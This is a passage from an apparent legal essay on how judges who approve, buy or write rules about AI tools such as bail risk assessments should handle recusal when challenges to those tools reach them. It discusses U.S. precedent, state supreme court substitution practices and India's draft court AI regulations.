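The procedure has weaknesses. People who may face AI evidence rarely know it in advance, so most comments on their behalf come from organisations. The approvals are also less independent than they look, because judges dominate every stage before the rule reaches Congress, and Congress approves it by taking no action.

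It doesn't remove judges' personal connections to the subject either. Law360's *Deepfake Mocks Judge Spearheading Judiciary Deepfake Rule* reports that an AI video on social media showed the judge as a Nazi who had sent an executive to prison "for being a Republican". In the ethics committees' terms, being targeted gives him experience of an issue, which may help him draft the rule. A lawsuit over the video would be a matter, which a different judge should hear.

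### Reviewing a rule the Court has approved

The Supreme Court decided in 1946 that it can review a rule it has already approved. In *Mississippi Publishing Corp. v. Murphree*, a man sued a publisher for libel in the federal court for northern Mississippi and served the papers in the south of the state. One of the Court's rules allowed this, but the company argued that Congress had not given the justices power to make it. Chief Justice Harlan Fiske Stone wrote that the Court's earlier approval of the rules "does not foreclose consideration of their validity, meaning or consistency". The Court then upheld the rule.

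Stone's position makes sense because the justices approve a text before any party has a reason to attack it, and a lawsuit gives them new facts and an opponent's argument. Even so, the earlier approval carries weight. In *Hanna v. Plumer* (1965), the Court said that a judge may refuse to apply a federal rule only if the advisory committee, the Supreme Court and Congress were all mistaken in thinking it valid. In *Shady Grove v. Allstate* (2010), Justice Scalia noted that the Court had rejected every challenge claiming that a rule went beyond what Congress allowed. Careful drafting could explain that record, and so could reluctance to admit a mistake, but the record alone isn't enough to tell which.

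The Court has been more willing to find that an evidence rule conflicts with the Constitution. In *Peña-Rodriguez v. Colorado* (2017), a state rule kept a defendant from using a juror's racist remarks to challenge the verdict. The justices held that the rule had to give way to the Constitution, although the federal rule is much the same. The advisory committee later considered adding a warning to the federal rule but decided the ruling was clear enough without one.

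Justices Hugo Black and William Douglas nevertheless objected in 1963 when the Court sent new procedural rules to Congress, because committees did the work and the justices merely lent their names to it. They wanted Congress to give the job to the Judicial Conference and spare the Court "the embarrassment of having to sit in judgment on the constitutionality of rules" it had approved. This would have protected the Supreme Court, where no higher court can correct a biased ruling, but the judges of the Judicial Conference would have faced the same problem in their own courts.

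The two justices' complaint also weakens their argument about embarrassment. A justice who has contributed little to a rule has little to defend, so the conflict is probably greater for the judges who draft it. If Rule 707 took effect, Furman might have to interpret a phrase he helped write.

Douglas objected again in 1972, when the Court approved the first Federal Rules of Evidence. He argued that the justices had not weighed the rules' merits, and he doubted their power to issue them. Congress blocked the rules and passed its own version, which took effect in 1975 without the Court's proposed rules on privileges, such as the one protecting what a client tells a lawyer. Any federal rule that changes a privilege still needs an act of Congress. The best answer to the charge that judges make evidence law for themselves is that elected legislators rewrote the judges' rules and kept the power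 to approve changes to privileges.

### Who can be sued over a rule

People who think a court rule is unlawful may be unable to sue the judges for writing it. In *Supreme Court of Virginia v. Consumers Union* (1980), a consumer organisation wanted to publish a guide to the lawyers in one county, but lawyers would not supply information because the state court's rules restricted advertising. The U.S. Supreme Court held that the Virginia justices had the same immunity as legislators for writing the rules and for refusing to change them. But the justices could be sued over their power to enforce the rules, because the Virginia court could start disciplinary proceedings against lawyers.

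The Tenth Circuit applied the immunity for rule-writing to New Mexico's justices in *Collins v. Daniels*. It also held that the state's bail bond association and several legislators, who had joined Collins's suit over the bail rules, had no standing. The enforcement exception gave Collins little help, because trial judges applied the rules and have immunity for their rulings in cases. Since 1996 the main federal civil rights statute has also barred most injunctions against judges over their judicial acts.

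People therefore usually challenge a court's rule as parties to a case in which the rule matters. This works tolerably well for a published rule, as New Jersey's justices showed when they rewrote their own rule in *Mercedes*, but badly for software that the defendant doesn't know the court has used.

A judge who buys software may have less protection from lawsuits than one who writes a rule. In *Forrester v. White* (1988), the Supreme Court held that a judge who fired a probation officer had no judicial immunity, because he was acting as an employer. Signing a software contract looks more like hiring and firing than deciding a case or writing a general rule. *Collins* left that question open.

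### How far software resembles a rule

A risk tool's decision framework comes closest to a court rule. It is general, a court can publish it, and a lawyer can argue that a line in it conflicts with a statute. A court that wants to use rulemaking as precedent should therefore adopt the framework as it would a rule, by publishing a draft, allowing time for comments, and giving reasons for the final version. During a pending appeal in 2017, New Jersey's courts administrator issued a memorandum on how to read the state's bail form without taking any of these steps.

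The comparison is much weaker for a commercial product. Anyone can read an entire evidence rule, whereas Loomis could not see how COMPAS weighed his answers. A rule's wording also stays the same until the judges change it, but a supplier may update its model between a defendant's hearing and the appeal. If the court has not kept the old version, the appeal judges may not be able to examine the system used at the hearing.

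Challenges to rules and to software also raise different questions. In *Murphree*, the justices had to decide what Congress had authorised, which both sides could argue from public documents. A challenge to software usually depends on facts such as its error rate, which a judge who helped to buy it may already have discussed with the supplier.

Judges could avoid part of this problem by writing the standard for products and leaving other people to decide which ones meet it. Rule 707 works this way. A judge who votes for it takes no view on whether a particular facial recognition program is reliable. The note to the redraft lists questions for judges, including whether the training data represent the relevant population, whether anyone has tested the system in similar conditions, and whether independent evaluators and the other side can examine it. Wisconsin could have asked the maker of COMPAS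 the same questions before using the tool.

Buying a product could still make it harder to apply the standard. Suppose a court AI committee approves a translation program for staff, and a prosecutor later offers the same program's translation of a threatening message as evidence. The prosecutor could argue that the court's approval shows the program is reliable, and one of the judges who approved it might have to rule on that argument. A committee can make this less likely by stating in each approval that it covers only office use and is not a finding that the program is reliable enough for evidence.

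## Deciding who should sit when the case arrives

When a dispute over an AI tool reaches a judge who helped choose or regulate that tool, the judge has to decide whether to hear the case. The answer depends mainly on what the judge did and what the parties disagree about.

### The recusal rules

Federal judges follow section 455 of Title 28, in the U.S. Code's *Judiciary and Judicial Procedure*. Subsection (a) makes a judge withdraw from any case in which "his impartiality might reasonably be questioned". Subsection (b) lists situations that always require withdrawal, and four of them could arise from work on AI:

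- The judge has personal knowledge of facts that the parties dispute.
- The judge held a government job and, in that job, advised on the proceeding or expressed an opinion on the merits of the particular case.
- The judge, or a spouse or minor child at home, has a financial interest in a party or in the subject of the dispute, or any other interest that the outcome could substantially affect.
- The judge is a party or is likely to be an important witness.

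The parties may waive a ground for disqualification that falls only under subsection (a) once the judge has disclosed it on the record, but they can't waive any ground in subsection (b).

Most states base their rule on Rule 2.11 of the ABA's model code, which is similar to the federal statute but has three relevant differences. The parties may waive any ground for disqualification except personal bias. A judge must withdraw after making a public statement, outside a court ruling, that commits or appears to commit the judge to a particular result. A trivial shareholding does not count, whereas under the federal statute a financial interest counts "however small".

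A committee vote doesn't fit neatly into these lists because the judge usually casts it before any case exists. Most arguments about a judge's AI work will therefore fall under the general test and depend on whether the judge has only a general view on policy or has formed an opinion on the particular case.

### Rehnquist and the Army's files

The best-known attempt to draw that line came in 1972 in *Laird v. Tatum*, a case about computers and files. People whom the Army had watched because of their political activity sued to stop the surveillance, and the U.S. Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that they had no standing. Justice William Rehnquist, who was in the majority, had worked at the Justice Department and testified for it at Senate hearings on federal data banks. The plaintiffs argued that he should have withdrawn.

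*Memorandum of Mr. Justice Rehnquist* explains why Rehnquist refused to step aside. No justice seems to have explained such a refusal before. He agreed that he had stated a view of the law contrary to the plaintiffs', but wrote that a new justice with no views on the Constitution would show "lack of qualification, not lack of bias". He had taken no part in the government's defence of the case, and he pointed to earlier justices who had sat in similar circumstances. Hugo Black helped to write the Fair Labor Standards Act as a senator and later voted to uphold it. Felix Frankfurter helped to draft a law on labour injunctions as a professor and then wrote the Court's opinion in a leading case on it.

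Rehnquist relied on the lawyer John Frank, who had studied the justices' recusal habits. In a passage printed with Rehnquist's memorandum, Frank concluded that justices who had been government lawyers withdrew when "they dealt with the precise matter and particularly with the precise case", and otherwise generally did not. Rehnquist also argued that a justice has a duty to sit unless disqualified, because nobody can replace a missing justice and a tied vote leaves the law unsettled. He conceded that the question was "fairly debatable".

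His memorandum drew wide criticism, and his decision to sit was part of the reason Congress rewrote section 455 in 1974, according to Oregon State University's *Actors in the Judicial Process*. The old section let each judge decide whether a connection to a party made it improper to sit. Since the change, a judge must step aside if a reasonable person would doubt the judge's impartiality.

The critics had a good point about the facts. In the hearings, Rehnquist had mentioned *Tatum* by name and questioned whether private citizens could bring such a suit when the government had not threatened them. The Court later decided the case on much the same ground. By Frank's own test, Rehnquist's testimony was closer to the precise case than Black's work on a general statute. Under the current statute, the plaintiffs could have argued that Rehnquist had expressed an opinion on the merits while working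 for the government.

His examples also apply imperfectly to judges who work on AI. They involved views about the law, whereas a dispute over a bail tool often depends on facts such as its error rate. And Rehnquist's colleagues had done their outside work before they joined the Court, while a judge on a court AI committee may still be running the programme when a challenge to it reaches the court.

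In his memorandum, Rehnquist says he had withdrawn from another case in which he had only given advice, and that his role had ended just before the lawsuit began. This supports a stricter approach than the memorandum's conclusion. A judge who followed that practice would withdraw from a suit about a particular purchase they had advised on, even if they gave the advice before anyone sued.

### Five kinds of involvement

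Suppose a county court uses a company's bail tool, and the tool rates a defendant high risk. He could argue that the judge should give his score little weight, or that the tool is too inaccurate for any court to use. The table shows whether a judge could likely hear each argument, depending on how the judge was involved with the tool. These are predictions, since nobody wrote the recusal rules with software in mind.

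| What the judge did | The defendant disputes only the weight of his score | The defendant says the tool is too inaccurate to use |
|---|---|---|
| Attended briefings | Sit | Sit, unless a briefing covered facts now in dispute |
| Drafted general guidelines | Sit | Probably sit |
| Voted to buy the tool | Sit, and disclose the vote | Withdraw |
| Publicly defended its accuracy | Probably sit, and disclose the statement | Withdraw |
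| Owns shares in the supplier | Usually sit if the holding is small | Withdraw if the ruling could affect the shares' value |

No rule requires judges to withdraw because they have been trained in how risk tools work. A supplier's demonstration is riskier. If the company told the committee that its tool performed well in a neighbouring county, and the parties now dispute that result, a judge who sat on the committee may have personal knowledge of a disputed fact. In federal court, the parties can't waive disqualification on that ground. Publishing the presentation would help, because the defendant's lawyer could then respond to anything the judge had learned from it.

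A judge who drafted general guidelines is in much the same position as Frankfurter. American courts have tolerated this, as when Justice Breyer sat in *Booker*. A guideline telling staff to check AI output has little bearing on whether a particular tool is accurate. Whether the judge should sit is less certain if the defendant wants an exception to a guideline the judge wrote. The European Court's ruling on the Guernsey packing shed would then favour assigning another judge, though an American court would probably let the drafter sit.

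Voting to buy the tool is different because the judge had to decide whether the evidence for it was good enough, which is the question the defendant now raises. Judges often reconsider their own decisions, and Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes reviewed rulings he had joined on his former court. But those rulings followed argument from both sides, and no defendant spoke at the committee's meeting. The judge can still hear routine bail cases in which nobody challenges the tool. If a losing bidder sues over the contract, the judge should withdraw, partly because the parties may want the judge as a witness. A draft bill would give Delaware's chief justice a vote on each AI-run company, which would create the same kind of conflict for each one.

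A judge who has told an audience that the tool is accurate gives the defendant reason to expect a particular ruling. Rule 2.11 disqualifies a judge whose public statement appears to commit the judge to a result. Calling this tool accurate in a speech probably meets that test, though praising risk assessment in general probably does not. The New Jersey brochure that called the state's assessment "proven", under the chief justice's name, falls somewhere between the two. The model rule exempts what judges write in their opinions, so a judge who upheld the tool in an earlier case may hear the next one.

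A federal judge who owns even one share in a supplier must withdraw from any case in which the supplier is a party. In a criminal case the supplier is usually not a party, so the judge has to consider whether the ruling could substantially affect the investment. Twenty shares in a company as large as Microsoft would hardly change in value if one county dropped a product, but the same sum invested in a start-up that sells mainly to courts could lose much of its worth. Shares held through an ordinary mutual fund don't count unless the judge helps to manage the fund. Serving as a party's director or adviser does count as a financial interest, so a judge on a supplier's advisory board must withdraw when the supplier is a party, even if the role is unpaid.

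If a judge has already spent substantial time on a case and then learns of a financial interest in a party, federal law lets the judge sell it and continue, provided that the outcome could not substantially affect the interest. Selling such shares before joining an AI committee is easier.

### A court with seven justices

Suppose a justice on a seven-member state supreme court sat on the state's AI commission and voted to recommend a bail tool. When a defendant challenges the tool's accuracy, the justice steps aside. The remaining six may split three to three, which normally leaves the lower court's ruling in place and sets no precedent.

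Her withdrawal may help the defendant less than he expects. Whoever appeals needs four votes to overturn the ruling, whether six justices sit or seven. If the defendant lost in the lower court, he still needs four votes, now from the remaining six justices. Her absence doesn't bring him closer to four, because she would probably have voted against him, although it does keep her from influencing the others. If he won there and the state appeals, her absence helps him, because the state has lost a likely vote.

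A judge's withdrawal can also leave the U.S. Supreme Court evenly split. Lazarus (2026), in *Lessons from the States for Promoting Procedural Regularity*, describes a 2025 case on whether Oklahoma could keep religious schools out of its charter school programme. Justice Amy Coney Barrett withdrew without giving a reason and the other eight justices split evenly, so the lower court's ruling stood without explanation.

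A substitute restores the seventh vote. Lazarus surveyed the states' highest courts and found that Washington, Hawaii, Missouri, Tennessee and Mississippi allow substitutes, while Michigan and Indiana leave the case to the remaining justices. It matters a great deal who chooses the substitute. In Missouri the chief justice does, and in Mississippi the governor may if the parties can't agree. If the chief justice chaired the court's AI committee, or the governor's corrections department bought the tool, someone with a stake in the tool would be picking the judge.

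Suppose that all seven justices signed a court order approving the tool. If they all withdrew, the defendant might have no final state court to appeal to. The rule of necessity lets judges with a conflict of interest hear a case when no judge without one is available. In *United States v. Will* (1980), the U.S. Supreme Court applied the rule to a dispute over federal judges' pay because every federal judge had a similar stake. It also held that section 455 had not abolished the rule. All seven state justices could probably hear the case on the same basis. New Jersey's justices did so when they reviewed their own bail rule, although they did not mention the rule of necessity by name.

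The rule of necessity lets the justices decide the case, but it doesn't remove their conflict. The rule is harder to justify here than in the pay case, because the state's other judges did not sign the order. If the law allows substitutes and the justices hear the case anyway, they should explain why. Lower-court judges would still have an institutional conflict, but they would not be reviewing an order they had signed.

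A court that relies on the rule should say so and explain what alternatives it considered. It could also appoint an independent expert to test the disputed claims about accuracy. If the defendant's claim rests on the federal Constitution, he may be able to take it to a federal court afterwards. A claim that the tool uses facts that state law forbids it to use would normally end with the seven justices.

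### Who rules on the request

In most states, justices decide for themselves whether to withdraw when their impartiality is questioned. Lazarus surveyed 51 high courts and received replies from 42. He counted fourteen states in which someone else can reverse a justice's refusal to withdraw, and found that nobody had done so in any of them over dozens of years. Justices may take more care when colleagues can check their decision, or colleagues may be reluctant to set a precedent that could later apply to them.

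The second explanation is a particular worry for AI tools, because the colleagues reviewing a judge's refusal to step aside may have approved the same tool. An outside judge would be a better reviewer. Justices Elena Kagan and Ketanji Brown Jackson have suggested a similar arrangement for the U.S. Supreme Court, with a panel of respected lower-court judges. In a 2023 statement about review by colleagues, all nine justices objected that reviewers could affect the outcome of a case by choosing who hears it. This objection is weaker when the reviewers will not vote in the case, though they could still favour one side.

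Lazarus also notices that when justices answer these requests, they often make the mistake of dismissing the person complaining as biased, which may well be true, without asking whether a neutral observer would have doubts. A defendant whom a tool rated high risk will always have a motive to object to the judge who bought it, but the judge can't tell from that motive whether the objection is reasonable.

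### Ways to avoid the conflict

A court can leave product approval to administrators so that no judge votes for a product. Judges then lose the chance to stop a purchase that conflicts with state law, such as a sentencing tool that counts acquittals. Written legal requirements would make up for most of that loss, but judges would still be reviewing their own staff's work.

Retired judges can bring courtroom experience to the committee without reducing the number of sitting judges available to hear cases. But some states also use retired judges as substitutes, and those who approve a tool would not be available to hear a challenge to it. A small state could run short of substitutes. Using outside experts avoids this problem, but the court would probably have to pay them and would have to check their ties to suppliers.

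Disclosure is the cheapest measure. A court could publish which judges attended which briefings, how they voted, and what they own, and a defence lawyer could check the list before the first hearing. Disclosure doesn't remove any conflict, and it may lead to more motions. The nine justices warned in their statement that explaining a recusal can encourage lawyers to engineer others, but Lazarus found no sign in the states' public record that such explanations had caused trouble. A missed conflict can also cost the parties money, because they may have to argue the case again.

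Substitutes give the court enough judges to hear the case, but they can make the law less predictable. If four regular justices and three substitutes uphold a tool by one vote, the regular court may decide the question differently a year later. States could reduce suspicion about who picks the substitutes by drawing names at random from judges who had no part in approving the tool.

Unlike the other measures, independent validation limits the harm a conflict can do. If a university team has tested the tool on local cases and published the results, a judge who voted for the tool has to explain any departure from the findings, and the defendant has evidence that doesn't come from the supplier. Validation takes money and time, and the researchers usually need data from the court itself. It also doesn't settle legal questions, such as whether the defendant may see the tool's weights.

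For a seven-member court, the most useful precaution is probably to keep the full court from voting on AI approvals. If two justices handle approvals and the other five stay out of them, those five can hear a challenge without any personal conflict. The two would lack the whole court's authority when dealing with a reluctant trial judge or a large supplier, but that seems acceptable if it keeps a majority available.

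### India's administrative side

India's Supreme Court has tried another approach, declining a case and dealing with its subject as an administrator. In December 2025 Kartikeya Rawal asked it to regulate the use of AI in the courts, because some judges had cited precedents that did not exist. He used a public interest petition, which lets someone sue on behalf of the public. Chief Justice Surya Kant and Justice Joymalya Bagchi accepted that the concern was valid. According to The Week's *SC declines PIL on regulating AI use in judiciary* (2025), they said the Court could address it on its administrative side, which runs the courts, and invited him to email his suggestions. Roy's *We are cautious* gives the same account. The judges declined to hear the petition but did not formally transfer it, and Rawal's lawyer withdrew it.

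The refusal was defensible. Rawal was not challenging a ruling against him, and his own lawyer called the petition non-adversarial, so nobody would have argued against his proposals. Writing rules for hundreds of courts also takes more information than one hearing can supply. But someone who emails a suggestion has no opponent who must answer it, no deadline for a response and no right to a reasoned reply.

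Six months later the administrative side of the Supreme Court of India published a detailed draft, *Regulations for Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Courts, 2026* (2026). It would ban all risk scoring in the courts, including for bail, which would remove the dispute that has caused the most trouble in America. The Court's AI committee invited public comments and extended the deadline to 15 July. In late November the Hindi newspaper Jagran still described the rules as a draft. The notices published with the draft do not mention Rawal's petition, and the Court had already issued a white paper on AI by the time of his hearing.

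Under the draft, a national body of at least twelve members, six of them judges, would approve AI systems and hear grievances about them. The Supreme Court and each high court would also have an AI committee, with at least three judges, that could approve tools. The draft also sets a presumption in favour of responsible adoption. Someone harmed by an approved translation program might therefore complain first to the body that approved it, and then go to a court whose judges had helped to set that presumption. India's Supreme Court can handle this problem better than a seven-member court because it has more than thirty judges and usually sits in groups of two or three. It could assign the case to judges who had no part in the approval, provided it kept a record of who had.

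In August 2026 the Court also declined a petition about AI in central and state government, including welfare and policing, and asked the central government to consider the petitioner's proposals (Shrivastava, 2026, *Supreme Court Declines Plea Seeking Regulation Of AI Use*). The judges can later review what the government does with those proposals without having taken part in it, but they did take part in making the rules for their own courts.
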